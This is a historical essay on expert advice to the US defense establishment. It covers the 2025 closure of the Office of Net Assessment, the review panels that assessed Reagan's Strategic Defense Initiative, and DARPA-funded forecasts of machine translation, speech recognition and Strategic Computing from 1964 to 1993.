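Outsiders cannot judge the office's overall record with much confidence because most of its reports were secret. CNAS credits the office's analysts with recognizing in the 1990s that China would become a military rival, when many people in Washington expected it to become a partner. This was a good forecast, but admirers remember the successes, as the veterans of Project Forecast did. Without a full list of what Marshall's staff predicted, nobody can say how often they were wrong. Secrecy also makes it hard to confirm the claim that the office achieved little.

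### The office's closure in 2025

On March 13, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close the Office of Net Assessment. According to Breaking Defense (2025), his memo assigned its civilian employees to other jobs, returned its officers to their services and canceled its contracts. He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office. A Pentagon spokesman said the new office would follow the department's strategic priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*).

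The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) put the office's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, out of a defense budget of about $850 billion. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had criticized the office for years, called it wasteful and ineffective. According to The Independent, he said he had recommended closing it when he spoke to Hegseth in January.

Politics probably also played a part. A researcher who had held contracts with the office had been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The day after Hegseth's order, a Defense Department social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore.

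Accounts differ on whether the office was later restored. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment* describes the closure as temporary and says that the office returned with a smaller budget, citing a *Washington Post* article of October 24, 2025, whose headline says that Hegseth "restores, downgrades" the office. But the Department of Defense's (2026) official list of key officials, current as of August 2026, places the director of net assessment among its former positions. It states that Hegseth abolished both the office and the post on March 13, 2025, and mentions no restoration.

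HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, which compiles official figures, shows that in June 2025 the Defense Department requested $3.46 million for one of the Office of Net Assessment's research programs in fiscal year 2026. The request came three months after the office closed. The money may have been meant for a rebuilt office, or the department may have carried the program over from the previous year.

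Both accounts could be true if Hegseth created a smaller office under a lower-ranking official. The department says its list is not comprehensive, so that official could be missing from it. The official record does establish that the director's post no longer exists. Marshall held that post for four decades, and it made him a principal adviser to the secretary.

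## Expert panels on missile defense after Reagan's 1983 speech

On March 23, 1983, during the military buildup that Team B's members had campaigned for, President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." He wanted to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight, and he asked expert panels about this goal only after announcing it. The resulting research program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars.

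Before the speech, the White House had received some expert advice on missile defense, most of it discouraging. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989), a critical history, describes how little this advice affected the decision. A year before the speech, a panel of the White House Science Council had studied new technologies and found none likely to have a revolutionary effect soon. Victor Reis, a physicist who worked for Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, had concluded that a space-based defense would be much easier to defeat than to build. When Keyworth showed him a draft of the speech, Reis compared the idea to Laetrile, a quack cancer cure. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, learned of the plan nine hours before the broadcast. Martin Anderson, a White House aide who favored the idea, later wrote that nobody suggested asking the Defense Department for a study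 "because we all knew it wouldn't work," since he expected the department to resist.

In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had told Reagan that missile defense deserved more attention. Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, later testified that the chiefs had discussed protecting American missiles, and that Reagan changed the aim to protecting people. John Bardeen, who had won two Nobel Prizes in physics, resigned from the Science Council in April because no scientists had reviewed the proposal.

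### The Fletcher panel

Two days after the speech, the White House ordered a study to guide the fiscal year 1985 research budget and the five-year defense plan. It issued the terms of reference in April, in *Study on Eliminating the Threat Posed by Ballistic Missiles* (1983). The experts had to assess what part defenses could play in future strategy and define a research program. According to Hafner's *Assessing the President's Vision* (1985), the technology panel had instructions not to embarrass the president, whatever it found.

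James Fletcher, who had run NASA in the 1970s, led the technology panel from June 1983. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) lists the panel's members, about 60 in all, and their employers. Ten worked at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, and five at one contractor, Science Applications. Others came from Hughes, Raytheon and Aerojet. Alexander Flax, the former Air Force research chief who had praised Project Forecast, led the group on Soviet countermeasures. Few people outside these organizations knew the secret research well enough to judge it, but many of the members' employers could expect money from any program the panel recommended.

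The panel considered attacks of up to 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads. It proposed a defense that would attack the missiles in every phase of their flight:

| Phase | What happens | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | The engines burn for a few minutes and are easy to see | Lasers, particle beams or projectiles, partly based in space |
| Post-boost | A small vehicle releases warheads and decoys | The same weapons, while the vehicle still carries some of its load |
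| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast through space for about 20 minutes | Cheap projectiles that collide with the warheads |
| Terminal | The air slows the light decoys, which exposes the warheads | Fast interceptors from the ground, with help from airborne infrared sensors |

The boost phase mattered most, because one missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys afterward. The panel used simple arithmetic to illustrate the value of several layers. If each of three layers lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, only 0.1 percent gets through all three, or 30 warheads out of 30,000. If each layer lets through 30 percent, 2.7 percent gets through all three, or 810 warheads. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. Hafner points out that layers that share satellites, a central computer or the same software could all fail together.

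The panel expected the hardest problems to need ten to twenty years of research. It thought the government could make an informed decision about development around 1990, deploy parts of the system in the 1990s and have an effective defense in the twenty-first century. Its most expensive budget option was $2.6 billion in 1985, according to Physics Today (1983). Congress had provided about $700 million for missile-defense research in 1983.

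### What the public summary left out

The public summary of the Fletcher report ended by stating that the panel's members had finished "with a sense of optimism" and that the challenges were "great but not insurmountable." The twelve supporting volumes were secret and, by Hafner's account, less optimistic. The public summary's illustration used a defense that was 99.9 percent leakproof, but he cites a trade magazine's report that the panel called such a defense "not technically credible" in the classified version.

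Fletcher told Congress that, "by taking an optimistic view" of new technologies, the panel had concluded that a strong defense could eventually work. The members had worded that sentence carefully so that all of them could accept it. The study therefore assumed optimism about the technologies, though a reader of the summary would have taken that optimism for a finding.

Still, the panel was fairly candid about the difficulties in its summary. It wrote that the defense would need about 10 million lines of reliable software, and that the panel had not yet worked out how satellites would survive an attack. In the classified version, it suggested protecting the satellites with shields weighing 100 metric tons or more, perhaps made of material from the moon or nearby asteroids.

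### The Hoffman panel

Fred Hoffman led a smaller group of outside experts on strategy. Another group, under the Pentagon official Franklin Miller, reviewed policy inside the government, but its report stayed secret. Hoffman's panel briefly endorsed Reagan's goal and then recommended much more modest defenses, first for Europe against shorter-range missiles and then for important military sites in the United States. These partial defenses would make a Soviet attack less likely to succeed and so strengthen deterrence, which Reagan wanted to stop relying on.

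Hoffman's panel calculated that four layers of defense, each stopping half the warheads that reached it, would stop 94 percent in all. But if the Soviet Union aimed 5,000 warheads at cities, about 300 would still get through, enough to destroy much of urban America.

The two panels also disagreed about arms control. Fletcher's panel said that the defense would depend partly on whether the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles. Hoffman's panel doubted that the Soviets would agree unless the defense already worked well. The panels' supervisors had discouraged contact between them, and no one resolved the contradiction before the deadline. The strategists therefore had to judge the value of a defense without knowing how good the engineers expected it to be.

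### The panels in Congress

In December 1983 the White House told officials in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983) that the studies "confirm" that an aggressive research program was feasible. This was a very weak finding, since the government can nearly always carry out research. A month later, in the directive authorizing the program, the White House made the stronger claim that the studies had confirmed that a defense "might eventually be developed."

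Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger released the two public summaries in March 1984 alongside his own report to Congress, which copied much of their wording. Hafner thinks this gave the false impression that the president, the panels and the department agreed. The Fletcher plan was also easy to support because it had room for almost every technology. Someone who wanted only ground-based interceptors could vote for the same budget as someone who wanted lasers in orbit.

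Congress provided a lot of money but always less than the administration wanted. The table gives the Defense Department's share, as reported in the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
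| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Total | 39.7 | 29.5 |

It is hard to know how much Congress would have spent on missile defense research without Reagan's 1983 speech. The Strategic Defense Initiative had $991 million in 1984, and all but $50 million came from projects that existed before the speech, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984). The program's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, testified that the Defense Department had already planned to spend about $15 billion on similar research from 1985 to 1989. Congress then appropriated $14.7 billion for those years. Physics Today's *SDI* (1987) gives a lower figure for the earlier plan, $11.2 billion.

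By Abrahamson's figure, the speech and the panels together brought the department no extra money in the first five years. But he had a reason to make the increase look small, and Congress would probably have cut the earlier plan too. The change in purpose is clearer, because the Army had planned much of its earlier work to protect MX missiles and shifted under SDI toward the long-term defense of whole regions.

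By 1986 the Fletcher report had lost some of its influence. In May, 49 senators signed a letter objecting that the missile defense budget had grown faster than the technology. Congress appropriated much less for 1987 than Fletcher's panel had thought necessary to explore all the approaches, although the amount was more than twice that for 1985.

### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society, the main professional association of American physicists, decided in November 1983 to study lasers and particle beams as weapons. DeLauer encouraged the study in writing the next month. The society turned to two private foundations for money, so it did not depend on the program, but it needed secret data from the government. In return for access, its panel let officials check the report for classified information. In November 1986 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, complained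 in *Suspicious Secrecy* (1986) that the administration's objections seemed to have more to do with politics than with security. The society had hoped to publish in the fall of 1985 (Physics Today, 1987), but the 424-page study did not appear until April 1987.

According to The Scientist's *APS*, which reprints part of the report, the panel estimated that every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. Excimer lasers, which fire short pulses of ultraviolet light, needed about 10,000 times more energy per pulse. The panel left out the nuclear explosions that would power an X-ray laser because that subject was too secret.

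A rough calculation shows why a factor of a hundred mattered. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and the narrowest possible spot is about as wide as the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. Suppose a laser in orbit has a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers, a mirror 10 meters wide, and a target 3,000 kilometers away. The spot would be about 0.8 meters wide under perfect conditions and perhaps one meter wide in practice, which gives an area of about 7,900 square centimeters. If burning through a hardened missile takes 10,000 joules per square centimeter, the laser must deliver 79 million joules.

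A 25-megawatt laser could destroy a missile in just over three seconds. In 150 seconds of the boost phase, it could destroy about 47 missiles if it needed no time to aim. Against 1,400 missiles launched together, the defense would need 30 lasers within range. But the satellites carrying the lasers would orbit the earth, and if only a tenth were within range during the attack, the defense would need 300. A laser with a hundredth of the power would need more than five minutes to destroy a single missile, by which time the missile's engines would have stopped.

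The Soviet Union could also have raised the number of lasers the defense needed from 300 to about 900 by building faster-burning rockets that could be hit for only 50 seconds. Paul Nitze, the administration's arms-control adviser, had set a test that addressed this problem. The defense had to survive an attack, and expanding it had to cost less than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overwhelm it.

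The laser physicists Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel led the American Physical Society (APS) study of directed-energy weapons. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who had served on the Fletcher panel, wrote a 70-page rebuttal. The three then argued about whether the study was too pessimistic in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). Two other members of the study group, Petras Avizonis and Robert Clem, had also worked for Fletcher.

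The studies disagreed less than the argument over them suggests. Fletcher's panel had said the critical technologies would probably need ten to twenty years of research, and the physicists said it would take "a decade or more" just to learn whether beam weapons could work. They differed mainly about when the government could make a sensible decision, which Fletcher put at about 1990 and the physicists at 1997 at the earliest. No beam weapon was close to ready by the early 1990s, so the physicists were right about this.

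Their study did not settle whether missile defense was possible by other means. By the time it appeared, the SDI office was emphasizing projectiles for the near term. According to a press clipping digitized by the Reagan Library (2025), the Livermore analyst Christopher Cunningham calculated that the defense would need 30,000 to 40,000 projectiles to deal with the Soviet missiles of the 1990s, and that many missiles would still get through if they carried decoys. SDI officials told a Senate committee that they might need 2,000 space shuttle flights to put the full system into orbit. NASA hoped for at most 16 flights a year, so the launches would have taken 125 years. Fletcher's panel had foreseen the launch problem and asked for a much larger rocket.

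### Reports for Congress and the Army

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had no missile-defense program to protect. In a 1984 paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, judged a near-perfect defense so unlikely that the government should not base policy on it. OTA published a longer report in 1985, after consulting specialists on Soviet doctrine, including Raymond Garthoff. OTA concluded that the United States could not guarantee its population's survival against a Soviet Union determined to prevent it. In 1988, OTA warned of a significant chance that the defense would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

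Even an Army Science Board panel with closer ties to the program had doubts about midcourse defense, a central part of the Fletcher plan. Fletcher's panel had written that new sensors and cheap projectiles appeared to remove the difficulties of the midcourse phase. In February 1989 the Army panel said there was too little information to know whether the defense could tell warheads from decoys in that phase.

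### The dispute over software

In May 1985 the SDI office invited David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the Navy, to join a panel on the computers that would manage the battle. The panel's nine members were to receive $1,000 a day, according to the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on June 28 and sent the office eight short essays, which he published in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

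Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust missile defense software, though he did not object to military work. Programmers would have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the Soviets would try to make those guesses wrong. Large programs normally become reliable because people use them, find errors and fix them. But programmers could not test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war, and a battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake.

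Parnas also thought that partial tests would be poor evidence that the software would work. An engineer who tests a bridge with 10 trucks and then 20 can be fairly confident that it will hold 15, because the strain changes smoothly with the load. A program can handle 10 targets and 20 targets and still fail at 15, because an unusual combination of events may trigger an instruction that has never run before. He doubted that artificial intelligence, which the Defense Department was funding separately in its Strategic Computing program, would help.

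Other members of the panel thought the consultant who quit had given up too soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. They continued as the Eastport Study Group and answered him in December 1985 in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*. The members agreed that the contractors' designs were bad, because the contractors planned the weapons first and left the software until later. They rejected a single, tightly coordinated system but thought the software was feasible if the defense consisted of many small groups of weapons that could fight mostly on their own. They thought engineers could test one such group and infer how the whole defense would perform.

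Decentralization would have made the software simpler but the defense less effective. If ten stations can each destroy ten missiles out of 100, and they choose their targets independently and at random, a missile has a 90 percent chance of escaping each station. Its chance of escaping all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35 percent, so about 35 missiles would survive. Perfect coordination would leave none. Simple rules, such as giving each station its own part of the sky, would recover much of the lost effectiveness. But the Fletcher design required a great deal of coordination, because it relied on tracking every object from launch to impact and passing the data from layer to layer.

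Parnas replied that stations that exchange any information still form one system, and that nobody could test that system in a real battle. He had the better argument about Reagan's goal, because a country that gives up deterrence must be nearly certain that its defense will work the first time. The Eastport group's answer fits Hoffman's goal better, since a defense that might fail could still make Soviet planners less confident of destroying American missile bases.

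### SDI as pressure on Moscow

Some supporters of SDI argue that its technical prospects hardly mattered, because it frightened Soviet leaders into an arms race they could not afford. This argument has some basis in what officials were thinking at the time. McFarlane told Congress that in early 1983 he had been thinking partly about "just stressing the Soviet system," and Andrew Marshall's office was then developing similar ideas about costly competition. Gerold Yonas also writes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he believes the program played some role in ending the Cold War. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he led the Fletcher panel's work on beam weapons and then became SDI's first chief scientist.

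Soviet leaders took the program seriously. When arms talks opened in March 1985, they wanted to ban even scientific research on space weapons, though they later decided the demand was not working, according to the CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986). At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, so whatever bargaining power the program had given him went unused at the summit.

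Soviet records give little support to the argument that pressure from SDI advanced arms control or helped end the Cold War. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) examined official documents and found serious concern about SDI, but no sign that it was decisive in advancing arms control. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) concluded that SDI had seriously complicated the negotiations and had not brought the end of the Cold War closer. He also found that the Soviet military, the arms industry and the political leadership never shared one view of the program. SDI may still have influenced some officials, and the documents may not record every private fear.

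Even if SDI was a bluff, technical accuracy mattered because Soviet physicists could assess the system themselves. In December 1986 Roald Sagdeyev, who directed the Soviet Space Research Institute, said that countermeasures would be much cheaper than the defense. He was speaking at a press conference meant to discourage the Americans, but many American physicists had reached the same conclusion. A government that believed this could answer SDI with decoys and faster rockets without matching American spending.

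In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. In 1991 the government reduced SDI's aim to stopping small attacks. By 1993 missile-defense research had cost $30.4 billion since 1985, including the Department of Energy's share, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*. None of the proposed layers was in service when the Secretary of Defense announced the "end of the Star Wars era" in May 1993.

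## Defense-funded forecasts of machine intelligence, 1964 to 1993

In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's panel at RAND forecast that computers would translate grammatically by the 1970s. The same year, three government agencies asked another group of experts whether to keep funding machine translation. Over the next thirty years, expert judgments about artificial intelligence (AI) helped to end most funding for machine translation, set the targets for a program on speech, and justify an extra $1 billion for computers that could see, talk and plan.

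### The ALPAC report

By 1964, the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation for about ten years, mainly to get Soviet science from Russian into English. Hopes rose in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences. Léon Dostert of Georgetown predicted that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. Ten years later machines still could not do this, and the agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice.

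The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays of RAND and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation. According to Hutchins's critical retrospective, *ALPAC* (1996), slow progress had disillusioned them both.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the government did not need more translation. The committee began with this question because it had decided to judge machine translation by its practical benefits, such as lower costs, and not by its scientific interest. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. No intelligence agency that the committee heard from was asking for more money for human translators.

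The Air Force was already using machine translation at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where editors corrected the computer's output. The committee compared this service with the alternatives. The table shows the JPRS price, originally $16 per 1,000 English words, converted to the same basis as the other prices.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force staff translators | $40 | No figure |
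| Machine translation with human editing | $36 | 109 days, or 44 for urgent documents |
| Air Force contract translators | $33 | About 75 days for a document of 8,000 words |
| JPRS | About $22 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The computer caused little of the delay. Documents waited in line for editing, typing and the insertion of figures. Editing and final assembly made up about 70 percent of the cost. Hutchins (2014) later summarized the committee as finding that machine translation was twice as expensive as human translation. By the committee's own figures, machine translation cost about two-thirds more than JPRS and slightly less than the Air Force's own translators, although the machine translation figure excluded overhead and equipment.

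Unedited machine translation was much cheaper, at about $8 per 1,000 words, but hard to read. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology. Another printed several possible translations of a word and left the reader to choose. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower and had 29 percent lower comprehension than people who read human translations.

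The committee calculated how many readers an unedited machine translation could have before their lost time outweighed the savings. Such a translation saved $13.97 per 1,000 words compared with JPRS. The committee assumed that each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours, which cost 80 cents at $10 an hour. With 17 readers, machine translation saved 37 cents, but with 18 it lost 43 cents. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations, so by this calculation it would have lost a lot of money using unedited machine translations.

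The result depended heavily on the assumed reading speed. The committee assumed that unedited output took twice as long to read, based on an experiment by one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll. If it had used the 21 percent from the physics test, the machine would have remained cheaper for up to roughly 70 or 80 readers. Unedited translations would then have been reasonable for a small office whose readers could tolerate the errors, though still not for 175 people.

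The committee concluded there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." It recommended supporting computer research on language as a science and practical help for human translators. In a West German experiment, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66 percent longer than those with one.

### The fall in funding and the long-term objection

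Hutchins writes that the report, published in November 1966, ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects, including the University of Texas and the CIA.

Some of the decline had come before the committee met. Georgetown's project received no new funding after 1963, and the Air Force, the largest sponsor, had cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $600,000 in 1963. Air Force spending rose to $2 million in 1964, when its translation service became fully operational, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. The sponsors were already losing patience when the report gave them a respectable reason to stop funding the work.

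ALPAC put the total cost of machine translation research at $19.8 million, of which the Defense Department had paid $11.9 million. Hutchins thinks American research received only $12 million to $13 million, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment, a British project and the committee's own expenses. The research produced few usable translations.

The common objection that the committee judged the near term correctly but missed the long term is only partly fair. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that nobody knew how soon. He thought a machine would first have to "understand" the text. The committee quoted him at length and agreed that the research should continue "in the name of science." Pierce later proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, because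 reviewers at the academy feared that the report would end support for that field too.

Hutchins's stronger objection is that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian. It did not ask whether a company selling machinery abroad might want rough translations of its manuals. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts from English into French, a task narrow enough for the methods of the time. Even the Air Force kept using machine translation, and in 1970 adopted a new system, Systran. Hutchins believes an early version of Systran produced one of the four samples the committee printed to show how bad machine translation was.

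The committee was therefore right about the timing, at least for the next decade or two, and did not deny that machines would eventually translate. Its main error was to judge the usefulness of machine translation as if everyone had the same needs as one customer. In 2026, AI models translate ordinary prose between major languages well enough for most everyday purposes, but people still check legal, diplomatic and literary translations.

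### The speech targets of 1971

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended a five-year program to build computers that could understand connected speech. The sponsor was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became DARPA in 1972. Newell's group set numerical targets that anyone could check in 1976, whereas goals in AI research were commonly vague.

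Several of the forecasters then worked on the program, in which Carnegie Mellon built the most successful system, Harpy. William Woods, a member of the group, was the principal investigator on BBN's $1,041,261 contract, according to the company's progress report *Speech Understanding Systems*. The group therefore had a reason to recommend the research and to choose targets that its members could reach. But the targets were still risky, because almost nobody had experience with connected speech in 1971.

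In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy compares the targets with Harpy's performance. He led the speech research at Carnegie Mellon, so he was reporting on his own group's work.

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected | Connected |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Room | Quiet | Computer terminal room |
| Microphone | Good quality | Close to the mouth |
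| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Grammar | Artificial | Artificial, with an average of 33 possible next words |
| Task | Narrow | Finding documents |
| Errors in meaning | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

Harpy clearly met the targets for vocabulary, errors and computing. It is generous to count five speakers as "many," and 20 to 30 sentences may be more than a slight adjustment. Even so, few forecasts from this period were as accurate, and Reddy could fairly call the program a rare case of a five-year AI prediction that came true on time and within budget.

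The artificial grammar made the task much easier by cutting the number of words Harpy had to choose among at each point from 1,011 to about 33 on average. Harpy's designers stored every sentence it could accept as a path through a network of words and sounds. As someone spoke, the program compared the sound with the possible paths and kept only the best match and those close to it. Harpy could not recognize even a sensible sentence if it was not in the network.

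Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, got 16 percent of sentences wrong with a simple grammar and 42 percent wrong with a more complicated one, even though the vocabulary was the same. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that a later, improved version interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly.

### Why DARPA ended the program

DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, listed speech understanding under "Programs Terminated" in his statement to Congress on the fiscal year 1978 budget. DARPA considered the research a success, reporting better than 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 words and calling this the first successful recognition of continuous sentences. It declared the research complete and left it to industry and the armed services to develop cheap equipment that worked in real time.

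The researchers and their sponsor measured Harpy's speed differently. Newell's group had set its target for a future computer that could carry out 100 million instructions per second, on which Harpy would have needed about 0.28 seconds to process one second of speech. DARPA reported that the best system took twenty times as long as the speech itself, so a three-second question took a minute to process. The two figures could both be correct if DARPA's came from a computer that carried out about 1.4 million instructions per second, a reasonable speed for a large research machine in 1976. Researchers could expect faster computers to solve the problem, but officers who wanted to give spoken orders did not yet have a system they could use.

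The researchers and Heilmeier also had different ideas of what the program was for. SRI, a California research institute that also held a contract, described the goal as a system that could converse with a person, but none of the program's targets measured conversation. The researchers regarded the 1976 systems as a first step, and Reddy wrote that it would take many more years of intensive research to learn what Hearsay-II could do. Heilmeier could point out that the program had run its five years and reached its goals.

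Heilmeier also pressed AI researchers to work on problems with a clear military use. He told Congress that a good proposal should explain what the researchers were trying to do, what was new about their approach, what difference success would make, and what it would cost. In the same statement, he reported DARPA's decision to end a "technically very successful" X-ray laser project because any military benefit was indirect and distant. He gave a different reason for ending the speech program, but researchers would have had trouble showing what difference a slow system for finding documents would make.

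Newell's group correctly predicted the direction and the date, but it misjudged usefulness, because a system could meet every target without being one the sponsor wanted to buy. Better targets might have included a test with soldiers who had never seen the grammar.

Speech recognition continued to progress with less attention. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx in 1987, and Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes it as the first system to accurately recognize large-vocabulary continuous speech from any speaker. In 2026 speech recognition is a standard feature of phones, although heavy noise and uncommon accents still cause errors.

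### The Strategic Computing plan

In October 1983 DARPA published a plan for a much larger program, Strategic Computing, which was to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The main history of the program, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), puts the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Congress gave missile defense about thirty times as much in roughly the same period.

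Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the program as a pyramid. Shared tools, including facilities for making chips, were at the bottom, followed by better chips, faster computers, AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. Kahn wanted to develop all the layers together and connect them. The machines were supposed to carry out ten billion instructions per second.

DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had to sell the plan to Congress and the armed services, and he wanted it to include military applications. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped choose three applications that seemed likely to follow from Kahn's technology and would interest the services. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and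 the Navy a system to help admirals manage a battle.

The plan gave dates for the abilities that each application needed.

| Application | Planned abilities and dates |
|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle | Follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986, cross open country in 1987, and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 |
| Pilot's assistant | Recognize about 100 words from a known speaker in severe noise by 1986, and connected speech from any pilot by 1989 |
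| Battle management | Understand sentences from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words by 1992 |

These dates rested on the assumption that researchers could make discoveries on a schedule. Engineers can schedule a bridge because others have built similar ones, but nobody had built a computer that could reliably tell a road from a shadow, so nobody knew how many steps remained. Each application in the pyramid also needed several advances at once, which made the problem worse. If a vehicle depends on five independent advances, and each has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

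DARPA both made the forecasts and sponsored the research. It consulted university researchers and companies, but many of them could expect contracts, and no independent panel checked the forecast dates before the agency presented them to Congress.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Cooper could also point to competition from Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had begun a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and communicate in ordinary language. Japanese companies had recently taken much of the market for memory chips, so Congress was ready to worry about computers too. Roland and Shiman describe how Cooper connected Kahn's ideas with this concern and with the Reagan administration's military buildup.

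The Japanese threat depended partly on a forecast about AI. Japan might build intelligent machines first if Kahn was right that they were within reach. If the technology was not ready, Japan would fail too, and the United States would lose little by waiting. Evidence of Japan's ambition did not show whether the technology was ready. American intelligence officers had faced a similar problem with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

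The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its researchers built experimental parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, but produced nothing like the machines that had alarmed Congress. Cooper's argument was still reasonable in one respect, because Japan was strong in chips and American companies needed better ways to design and make them.

### The results by 1993

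The vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck built by Martin Marietta, made its first public run in May 1985, following a road near Denver for about a kilometer at roughly 3 kilometers per hour. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers per hour on its test road and had crossed a short stretch of rough ground at less than walking pace. Shadows, mud and changes in the light interfered with its camera-based vision. Roland and Shiman write of a "tyranny of the demonstration," because preparing for the next public run left engineers less time to work on the underlying problems of vision. DARPA stopped the road tests in 1988.

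Lockheed tested a pilot's assistant in a flight simulator, but the Air Force did not put it into its fighters. The Navy had more success with the battle-management project. The Pacific Fleet used one of the project's programs to track the readiness of its ships and suggest replacements for any that broke down. The program was useful for staff work but was far from being able to discuss a battle with an admiral.

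Speech recognition came closest to its schedule. By 1993 laboratory systems with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words could recognize newspaper sentences read aloud by people whose voices were not in the training data. They still made many mistakes, and newspaper sentences read in a quiet room are easier to recognize than orders given in a command center.

The forecast of computing power also came true. In 1993 a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, a company that DARPA had supported, performed about 60 billion arithmetic operations per second, well above the ten billion instructions in the plan. However, it filled a large room and would not have fit in a truck. Faster hardware was also not enough at that point, because the researchers did not have software that could have made it intelligent.

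Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised," although it had some remarkable technical successes. DARPA's managers kept the parts that worked, mainly the parallel computers, and continued under the name "high performance computing." They changed the official goal from machine intelligence to a set of difficult scientific calculations. This was a sensible use of what they had learned, but it also meant that they never had to report a final result for the original goal.

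DARPA had commissioned the history and paid for most of the research. Steven Squires, who ran its computing office, wanted the historians to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues. His successor, Howard Frank, later tried to cancel the contract because he thought a favorable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. The historians finished without DARPA's money, and many of their best documents came from the garages and attics of former employees. They never saw all of the agency's files, but their account is probably more independent than most sponsored histories.

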